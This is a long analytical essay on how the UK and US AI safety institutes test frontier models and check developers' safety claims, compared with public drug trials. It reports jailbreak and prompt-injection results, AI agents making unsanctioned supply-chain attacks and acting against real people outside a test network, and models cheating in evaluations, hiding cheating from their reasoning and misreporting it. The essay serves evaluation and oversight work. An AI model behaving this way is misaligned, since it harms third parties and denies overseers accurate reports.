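Z.ai had published nothing about GLM-5.2's safeguards, its hacking ability or its resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent reads. CAISI therefore had no claims to check and supplied the first figures. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. But it refused none of 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on software when testers didn't describe them as malicious. It also answered sensitive questions about biology much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. None of the public hijacking attacks CAISI tried succeeded.

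The comparison with American models has a weakness because CAISI tested those models with the filters the public gets, including separate programs that screen for dangerous topics, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers. It acknowledged that the developers' online services might give different results, especially on safeguards. The test may therefore overstate the risk from Z.ai's own service. It is a fairer test of a downloaded copy, but it probably understates the risk from one, because a skilled user can remove an open model's refusals altogether.

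American developers do report on safeguards, but often in a form that an institute's results can't confirm. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this model, released in September 2026, resisted 99.79% of attempted hijackings in one set of tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. These figures are averages over many attacks, whereas CAISI searches for the attack that works best against each model and reports how often that one succeeds. Real attackers can keep trying until something works, so a model with a very good average may still have a serious weakness.

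In February 2026, AISI described a search of this kind, in which an automated method produced jailbreaks that worked on many different requests against the best-defended systems. This was seven months before Astra's release, so it doesn't test OpenAI's claim that Astra is much harder to jailbreak, but it is a reason not to accept such a claim on the basis of a fixed list of attacks. OpenAI seems to recognize this, since it also tested Astra against attackers that adapt to the model's answers.

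### Two institutes rank two hackers

Both institutes have measured the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so rival companies' models can be compared on the same tests.

AISI uses 95 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On the hardest level, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, Digital Today reports. With so few tasks at that level, a gap of 3 points could easily be due to chance. CAISI's figures for a similar set of 285 tasks were 70.5% and 65.6%, a gap that is also within the range of chance.

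The order reversed on ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%, a gap far larger than the margins of error. Which company has the more dangerous model therefore depends on the kind of hacking tested. Similarly, a drug in the antipsychotic trials could rank best on symptoms and worst on weight gain.

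AISI also tests whether a model can complete a whole attack on a simulated company network, a 32-step exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish it, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts. By July 2026, the best models finished it in 6 or 7 of 10. The simulated network has no defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty, so these figures overstate how well the models would do against a well-protected company.

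Scores can also vary between reports by the same institute. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's early July report and 24% in a joint report with AISI two weeks later. A difference of a few points between a developer's score and an institute's is therefore weak evidence that either is wrong.

### Did GPT-6 Astra stay within its limits?

The clearest conflict over safety is about GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI released the model on September 3, 2026, it claimed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it acted more as its developers intended. In particular, OpenAI found Astra better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol.

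On September 28, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software the target depends on. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes attempts against people who maintain open-source software.

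Both results could be correct. OpenAI counted many kinds of misbehavior in ordinary coding work, while AISI looked at one kind in a setting that gave the model a chance to attack. A model could misbehave half as often overall and still misbehave more often in that setting. Greater hacking skill might also explain part of the increase, because a less skilled model may not detect that such an attack is possible.

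AISI's result nevertheless conflicts with the general claim that Astra is better at staying within its authorized scope. OpenAI had already softened that claim on September 9, when it revised the system card to explain that finding no failures in its tests does not show the model is reliable in other settings, and to say more about the model's awareness of being tested.

In a hacking test that began on July 25, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' filters off. Some models left the simulated network and acted against real people and organizations. AISI identified 19 such actions, which Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI confirmed that two of the 19 involved its model, which leaves 17 for Mythos 5.

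That split doesn't show that Sol is safer. The actions may have been concentrated in a handful of runs, since one run that goes badly wrong can produce many of them. The public also can't get either model with its filters off. But the incident revealed behavior the testers had not been looking for.

### Five models that cheated

In July 2026, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which tested whether models break rules to solve a task. Each model had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, under rules about what it could attack. The paper defines cheating as taking a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. Some models cheated without being told to, for instance by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the software that was running the test.

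AISI used another AI model to read the record of each run and flag cheating. It refined this monitor to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by testing it on cases that staff had identified by hand. Because the monitor still misses some, AISI treats the cheating rates as minimums.

All five models cheated in some runs. The rates in the table come from *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), which reports 475 runs per model. The intervals are rough and assume that runs are independent.

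| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% | 11% to 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% | 10% to 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% | 9% to 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% | 7% to 12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% | 5% to 10% |

The differences between models from the same company could be chance. OpenAI's models together cheated in about 13% of runs and Anthropic's in about 8%, a gap that is harder to explain by chance. But the models attempted the same tasks, so a few tasks on which one company's models cheated often could account for much of the gap. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others, and AISI concluded that how a company trains its models matters a good deal.

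AISI reports that the models did not consistently acknowledge cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half of the time. News coverage made this sound worse than it was, with Constantin reporting that most of the models would not admit to having done anything wrong. Some models accurately described what they had done but called it allowed, which is different from denying it and may have been a real misunderstanding of the rules. The practical problem is much the same, though, for someone relying on a model's account of its own work.

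Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, didn't solve the problem either. Models often cheated without mentioning it in that reasoning. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

AISI did not compare its rates with figures from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the test neither confirms nor contradicts any particular claim by either company. Developers and outside researchers had been reporting this kind of behavior for more than a year. AISI's contribution was to give five models from two companies the same tasks and count the cheating the same way.

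The results also matter for the institutes' other work because a model that cheats can appear more capable than it is. AISI therefore checks transcripts by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating has inflated its published results, though it can't rule out undetected cheating. Cheating also seriously affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

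### Does CAISI favor American models?

CAISI first compared Chinese and American models in September 2025, when it tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model outperformed DeepSeek's on almost every benchmark. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

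Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, welcomed the report as proof that "American AI dominates" and warned against relying on foreign AI. The administration had ordered CAISI to test Chinese models. A government that wants its own industry to win therefore chose the question, ran the test and announced the result, much like a drug company comparing its product with a rival's.

However, CAISI has also published results that favor Chinese companies. In 2025, it found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best one for similar performance, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks. CAISI had chosen that American model partly for its low price, which made the comparison harder for DeepSeek to win. CAISI also called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model at its release. It said much the same of an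 earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which it considered the best Chinese model at the time.

Britain's AISI found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro had about the same hacking ability as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of a model released four months earlier, which fits the British range. CAISI's gap for V4 Pro is larger, at eight months, but it covers mathematics, science and software as well as hacking. The agreement supports CAISI's measurements, although the two institutes work closely together and could share the same mistakes.

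The institutes may share a mistake in how they limit tokens. When they jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, they limited each attempt to 100 million tokens. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. A model that uses more tokens to work through a problem could hit the limit before it had done all it could, and if its tokens are cheap, a real attacker would pay for more. A limit in dollars might produce a smaller gap.

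The limit is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets a hacker run any code on the target's machine, while the best American models achieved it on about 20 of 41 flaws. The institutes called their assessment preliminary, partly because they could run only some of their usual tests.

CAISI may introduce more bias through what it chooses to publish than through how it measures. Its reports on DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai name the company and list the model's weaknesses, and two of them compare the developer's claims with CAISI's results. Under its original name, the center helped publish tests of American models in 2024. If it now publicly examines only foreign developers' claims, readers will get a one-sided picture even if each report is accurate.

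### Has an institute reversed a developer's ranking?

CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the closest parallel to the drug comparisons. DeepSeek ranked its model level with two recent American models, and CAISI found it clearly behind them on tests chosen in advance. But the ranking compared ability, and CAISI belonged to a government that wanted American companies to be ahead.

The best candidate for an overturned safety ranking is AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ranked Astra above its earlier model for staying within its limits, but AISI found the opposite order for one kind of attack. The reversal applies to one narrow outcome, much like ALLHAT's heart failure result for amlodipine.

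Neither institute appears to have overturned a company's claim that its model is safer than a competitor's. AISI's cheating test could have done so, because it gave two companies' models the same tasks, but AISI did not design it to check such a claim.

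## Access to models, freedom to publish and company responses

ALLHAT, CATIE and similar trials tested drugs already on sale, so a company could make the work harder but couldn't prevent it. When Genentech refused to supply its eye drugs for CATT, the National Eye Institute tested them anyway. AI institutes, by contrast, can test a closed model before its release only if the developer agrees. In the autumn of 2026, a White House request interrupted the British institute's access to new American models. An institute's findings also do little good if a government keeps them secret or the developer ignores them.

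### What an institute can test without permission

An institute can download open-weight models and pay to use most closed ones once they are on sale, but the closed models come with the developer's filters on. To test what a closed model can do without those filters, the institute needs the developer's help. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can switch the filters off because developers treat it as a trusted testing partner, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

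Some models never go on general sale. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, only through what it calls "trusted access programs", and at release offered it only to American organizations. A British institute can't simply buy the model the way any American eye doctor could buy Lucentis.

At the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, companies agreed that governments should test their models before release, according to a UK government report on AISI's early work. The agreement has no legal force. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe AISI as dependent on developers' goodwill, a dependence that only new legislation could change. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers.

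Voluntary testing has some advantages. A company that trusts a tester may hand over an unfinished model or explain how its filters work, which it might not do under a legal demand. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. But the company decides which models to submit, and when. If drug companies could have chosen which of their products public researchers studied, they probably would not have chosen the ones in ALLHAT.

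### The White House asks companies to wait

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic said the government was concerned because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By July 1, Fable 5 was widely available again, but Anthropic was restoring Mythos 5 only to American organizations that the government had approved. AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July, so it evidently had a separate arrangement.

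That arrangement did not cover the next version. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more organizations access, including some abroad. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released at about the same time.

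On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official had confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering the models launched that week. If so, AISI had already lost its chance to test them before release.

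Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that US officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The concern is reasonable, because a model that finds unknown software flaws is a danger to anyone who hasn't fixed them. The case for making Britain wait is weaker, because AISI tests models to find such dangers and had assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability jointly with its American counterpart only two months earlier.

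A senior official also told Politico that it had been US policy to review every new frontier model first. AISI's test of Astra fits that policy only if American agencies had finished reviewing Astra beforehand.

Muncaster (2026) writes in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the administration blocked foreign testers' access, while Politico described a request. The difference may have been small in practice, because the companies had seen in June that the government could force a model off the market within days of its launch. That month, OpenAI had also limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request, though it objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

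The administration soon changed its mind. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models. Muncaster reports that these included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Cabinet Office wrote in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the tests followed work with developers and the US government.

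Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was longer for Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos 5.1, which the company had withheld since early September. A delay of a few weeks hardly matters in an eight-year drug trial. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol only 19 days after Astra, so a tester who waits 17 days can miss the whole period in which a warning might change a release.

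AISI lost access because of a decision by another country's government, and more money would not have prevented that. Stan notes that Bloomberg calls AISI the best-funded government AI body in the world. Britain could pass a law requiring developers to share their models, but an American company might then face conflicting demands from the British and American governments.

Depending on companies for access could also make an institute reluctant to embarrass them. There is some evidence that AISI has resisted this, since on September 28 it published its finding about Astra's supply-chain attacks while its access to OpenAI's next models was in doubt. But outsiders see only the results an institute publishes, so they can't tell whether it has withheld others.

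### Results that only officials see

In the United States, the main dispute has been over publication. On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On June 30, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). His letter responds to press reports of the pause, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

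The pause either ended within weeks or did not apply to Chinese models, because CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models in July: GLM-5.2 early in the month and Kimi K3, jointly with AISI, later on. The second possibility would matter more, because it would leave American developers' claims without a public check. Budd's letter hints at the political incentives. In it, Budd praises CAISI for comparing Chinese models with American ones and for exposing DeepSeek's security weaknesses, but doesn't mention any problem that CAISI found in an American model.

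In April of that year, the White House also removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website describing testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason. A center whose director can lose the job so quickly is poorly protected if a test result displeases the government, though neither event shows that officials altered a result.

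The executive order, which President Trump signed on June 2, gave much of the work to other agencies. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. The government can also examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release if their developers agree.

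*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House had finished a framework for these tests by early August. The White House still hadn't released the framework by September 10, when CBS News reported on the delay. Without it, outsiders couldn't know what a model had to do to pass, or whether failing had any consequences.

Institutes have good reason to keep some results secret, since a full account of how a model broke into a system could help someone else do the same. But an institute can publish a score without publishing the attack, as both institutes have done with their hacking tests. It could also state whether its results agreed with the developer's. If the public learns neither, a test may still help the government protect its own computers, but it can't correct a misleading system card.

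Public registration of trials made it harder for drug companies to hide the ones that went badly. A classified test with an unpublished framework doesn't give the public that protection, whoever runs it. The administration has asked companies to be more open, at least with the government. On October 9, its new AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, The Straits Times reports.

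### Europe can demand access

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The Commission can evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the company's software interface or by other technical means, including the source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

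On paper, these powers go well beyond AISI's. They may include access to a version of the model without its usual filters, which AISI gets only by agreement. But the law has a different purpose from a public drug comparison. The Commission may evaluate a model to check whether its provider is obeying the Act, when documents alone can't settle the question, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. Neither ground covers comparing two companies' models just because buyers want to know which is safer.

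The Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The Commission therefore probably can't demand the early access that AISI receives, although it is arguable whether the exemption still applies when a company uses a powerful model internally for months before selling it. In that respect, the European system resembles the drug trials, whose investigators studied products already on sale. The Commission must also protect trade secrets and other confidential information it obtains, so a compulsory test would not necessarily lead to a public report.

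### AISI loses control of a test

A public tester also has to handle dangerous models safely, and AISI failed to do so in the July 2026 hacking test, in which AI agents acted against real people and organizations. In its incident report, AISI accepts much of the blame. It had given the agents open internet access without monitoring designed to watch the test live, and it hadn't told them not to deceive people. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules.

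On July 28, three days after the unwanted activity began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. The investigation found no evidence of real harm, but AISI admits that in several cases only the caution of the people targeted prevented it.

The report also gives figures missing from early news coverage. The agents broke out of their task in 10 of the 122 runs. These were nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent, but they were not, because some agents found and used what an earlier agent had left online, and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

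AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It had tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The White House request was still in force at that point, so AISI was waiting for some of the models it wanted to examine.

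The incident damages trust in both AISI's security and its measurements. A faulty instruction can make a model look less capable, or push it toward cheating that it would otherwise avoid. AISI is reviewing its past tests for similar behavior that staff may have missed, and now checks that each task can be solved as intended. Until it reports the results of that review, readers have some reason to be careful with its earlier figures, especially those for rule-breaking.

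However, AISI found the problem through its own monitoring, published its mistakes within weeks and warned the people affected. It also described the behavior of two companies' models in a way that neither company would have welcomed. A tester that discloses such a failure deserves much more trust than one that hides it.

AISI still describes its safety practices as strong, but it exists to check such self-assessments by others, so it planned an outside review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. It arranged this review only after something had gone wrong, whereas large drug trials, including ALLHAT, usually arrange such oversight before they begin.

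Private companies had accidents too. Meta disclosed that a testing error had given one of its models internet access, and the model then exploited a weakness at another company, according to Scientific American. OpenAI's agents escaped containment on their own. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cautions against treating these incidents as the same failure. His point applies to AISI, which had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, so they did not escape from their sandbox. The companies' accidents make it hard to argue that testing should stay with developers because they are more careful. But AISI's failure gives any company or government that wants to withhold a model a respectable reason to do so.

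### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

Stephen Casper and colleagues searched for public evidence that companies respond to outside tests. They collected reports from government institutes, universities and independent evaluators, published between March 2023 and August 2026, and sorted the findings. Harvard's Belfer Center, a policy research institute, published the results in November 2026 as *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*

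| Category | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about leading models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific, proportionate response on record | 154 |

A finding counted as adverse only if it rested on evidence and described a possible hazard of a kind that developers' own safety policies recognize. The researchers set the criteria for significant risk in advance. They found no adequate public response to 86% of the findings that met those criteria, and an adequate response to the other 25.

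The survey counts a measure as a response only if the company documented it specifically, as with a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly attributed it to the outside finding. A real improvement that the company never linked to the finding would not count.

The 86% may include warnings that companies acted on, so it does not measure the share they ignored. A company may fix a weakness quietly because attackers would learn from an announcement what to try on older models or on a competitor's. It may already have known about the problem, or heard about it from several people, and see no reason to credit one of them. It may also address the problem when training its next model, where no single change corresponds to a single finding.

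Some findings may not need a new safeguard. When AISI measures a model's hacking ability with the filters off, the filters on the public version may already be the right response. Companies can also have good reasons to disagree with a finding, though explaining those reasons would help readers.

These possibilities could greatly change the result. If companies had privately fixed half of the 154 problems, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Nobody outside the companies knows how many they fixed. The survey is therefore good evidence that companies seldom disclose a response, but weak evidence about how often they respond.

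The survey also can't show how institutes compare with other testers, because its published totals combine government reports with those of universities and private evaluators. It may understate what institutes achieve by working with developers before release, since it covers only public reports and would miss a problem that the company fixed before launch and the institute never published. The dozens of vulnerabilities that AISI found in pre-release tests may include such cases.

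The count could also be too high, because a company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work. Retesting the model provides better evidence than the announcement. For example, AISI's July 2026 study of cheating showed that whatever companies had tried by then had not solved the problem.

Governments did not respond much more visibly than companies. Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, only one of them through binding action. This count may also miss some responses, since officials may act on a finding without citing it, particularly when the work is classified.

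Doctors' response to ALLHAT was also weak, but researchers could measure it with prescription records that no drug maker controlled. No comparable public record shows what an AI company changed in a model after a warning. Outsiders can't tell whether the company fixed the problem unless it explains what it changed or someone repeats the test.

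## How a public comparison of AI models could copy the drug trials

A government could use most of ALLHAT's design to compare AI models, and parts of it would be easier than with patients. A model can attempt the same task hundreds of times, starting afresh each time, so a comparison that took eight years with blood pressure drugs might take weeks. It would be harder to show that a test score predicts harm in ordinary use, or that a model behaves the same way when it recognizes a test as it does otherwise. Gray Swan, an AI security company, already runs a similar comparison, but its margins of error are wide and the company also sells tests to developers.

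### What carries over

A drug company can bias a trial in its favor through its choice of comparator and dose. In an AI test, the equivalent choices are the tasks, the instructions, the software tools a model can use and the scoring rules. The investigators in a public comparison should make these choices, though developers could recommend settings for their own models, as drug makers advised on doses in CATIE.

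Independent control must also include the right to publish. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, lists terms that appear to be OpenAI's for GPT-5. Under these terms, outside evaluators could publish after the model's release without the company's approval, provided they had tested the released model independently. A public comparison of models already on sale could work under similar terms. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack genuinely independent audits, so readers can't rely on the companies to arrange an equivalent check.

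Testing rivals under identical conditions is simpler with AI models than with drugs. Drug trials need randomization because no two patients are alike, and most patients can't try every drug from the same starting point. AI testers can give every model the same tasks, tools and budget. They only have to reset the system after each run, because otherwise one agent can find what another left behind, as happened in AISI's July 2026 hacking test.

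Blinding still matters wherever people take part. In spring 2025, AISI and Gray Swan ran a public contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave, and about 62,000 succeeded. Gray Swan (2025) reports that the organizers kept the models anonymous during the contest, so participants could not easily try harder against the models of a company they disliked. A public comparison could also hide the models' names from the people who score the runs.

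The investigators would also have to name one primary outcome, such as the share of runs in which an agent breaks a stated rule to complete its task. They would have to decide in advance whether failed attempts count and who settles doubtful cases. AISI counted attempts in its cheating study whether or not they succeeded, and a tester who counted only successful cheats would report lower rates for the same behavior.

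Fixing such details beforehand is practical even for very large AI experiments. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on cheating, covering 20,111 agents built on six leading models. A public comparison's registration should also include a deadline for publishing the results, whatever they are. Registration seems to have reduced the effect of sponsorship in psychiatric drug trials.

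If the investigators want to show that two models are equally safe, they also need a margin, which is the largest difference in cheating rates they will accept. If a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day, a margin of 2 percentage points would allow up to 200 extra cheating incidents a day. That might be tolerable if the agents were skipping a minor check, but not if they were deleting other people's files, so more serious behavior calls for a smaller margin. Developers shouldn't set the margin.

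### How many runs would it take?

Suppose one model cheats in 4% of runs and another in 8%. The investigators want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. A standard approximation gives the number of independent runs needed for each model:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true cheating rates, 0.04 and 0.08. The value of z₁ depends on the significance threshold and is 1.96 for this test. The value of z₂ depends on the chance of detecting the difference that the investigators want and is 0.84 for 80%. The squared sum is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.112 and the squared difference is 0.0016, so n is about 550.

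Showing that two models are similar takes more runs. If both really cheat in 4% of runs, the formula for showing that one is less than a margin d worse than the other is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

With a margin of 2 points (d = 0.02) and a one-sided 5% test (z₁ = 1.645), n is about 1,200. This tests only for non-inferiority, so a pass doesn't rule out that the model is much better than its rival. To show that the rates are within 2 points of each other, the investigators have to pass two such tests, one in each direction. Keeping an 80% chance of passing both raises z₂ to 1.28 and n to about 1,650.

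| What the investigators want to show | Independent runs per model |
|---|---|
| Rates of 4% and 8% differ | 550 |
| Rates of 4% and 6% differ | 1,900 |
| One model is less than 2 points worse than another (both truly 4%) | 1,200 |
| Two models are within 2 points of each other (both truly 4%) | 1,650 |

These figures are for one pair of models. Five models make ten pairs, and a simple correction for ten comparisons would raise the 550 to about 930. CATIE had too little statistical power partly because it divided its patients among five drugs. Adding runs to an AI test costs much less than adding patients to a trial.

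However, the runs have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same scenario are not. Suppose a test has 25 scenarios, and a model always cheats in one of them and never in the others. If the testers run each scenario 22 times, they get 550 runs and a cheating rate of 4%. If two of the 25 scenarios had been like that one, the rate would have been 8%. Repeating the scenarios measures the model's behavior in those 25 more precisely, but gives little information about its behavior in any others.

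Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different scenarios) to 1 (identical results). If ρ is 0.2, the 550 runs give only as much information as about 106 independent runs, and no number of repeats of the 25 scenarios could give more than the equivalent of 125. With five runs per scenario, the testers would need about 200 scenarios to match 550 independent runs.

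Giving both models the same scenarios recovers some of this loss. If a scenario makes both models more likely to cheat, much of its effect cancels out when their cheating rates are compared. This helps more when the models tend to cheat in the same scenarios, which a small pilot test could check.

Agents' results are also not independent if the agents can see each other's work. In Vaid's experiments with networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. One early cheat could raise the cheating rate for a whole network. Testers should either isolate the agents or treat each network as a single observation.

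### Gray Swan's tracker

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan launched a public comparison of leading models on 17 safety benchmarks. According to the company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, its researchers write the benchmarks, keep the test items private, test each new release and publish every result. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task.

That test uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

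| Model | Developer | Average cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be luck, but the order near the top is much less certain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. If that is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as one from 140 independent runs. With that many runs per model, the investigators in the worked example would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference between 4% and 8%, unless testing both models on the same scenarios helped a great deal. Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon have almost exactly those rates.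 The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so cheating every time in one more scenario would raise a model's score by about the gap between these two.

The ranking also depends on which outcome is measured. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the top seven places for avoiding reward hacking, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best at resisting indirect prompt injection, a kind of hijacking that CAISI also tests. The chance of an attacker succeeding within 15 attacks was 2.3% for Argon, 2.5% for Carbon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. With 17 benchmarks, several companies can find one on which their model looks good. Gray Swan published all the results, which limits this problem but doesn't determine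 which benchmark should count most.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, controls what it publishes and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private tests to AI developers, so it is ranking models made by the kind of company it hopes to sell to. *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, a Gray Swan marketing page, offers "frontier labs" findings rigorous enough to cite in their model reports. There is no sign that this conflict has changed a score, and Nvidia's model did worst on prompt injection even though Nvidia is helping Gray Swan develop 12 more tests. Readers would still struggle to detect a subtler bias, such as a choice of scenarios that suited a customer.

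A public version could remove that conflict. It could also add what the tracker lacks for close comparisons, mainly several times as many scenarios and a primary outcome and margin set in advance. It could be legally required to continue, whereas a company can drop a free service that stops paying for itself. A government could fund an outside team to run the comparison, as the US government did with CATIE, which university researchers led.

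### Models that change every few months

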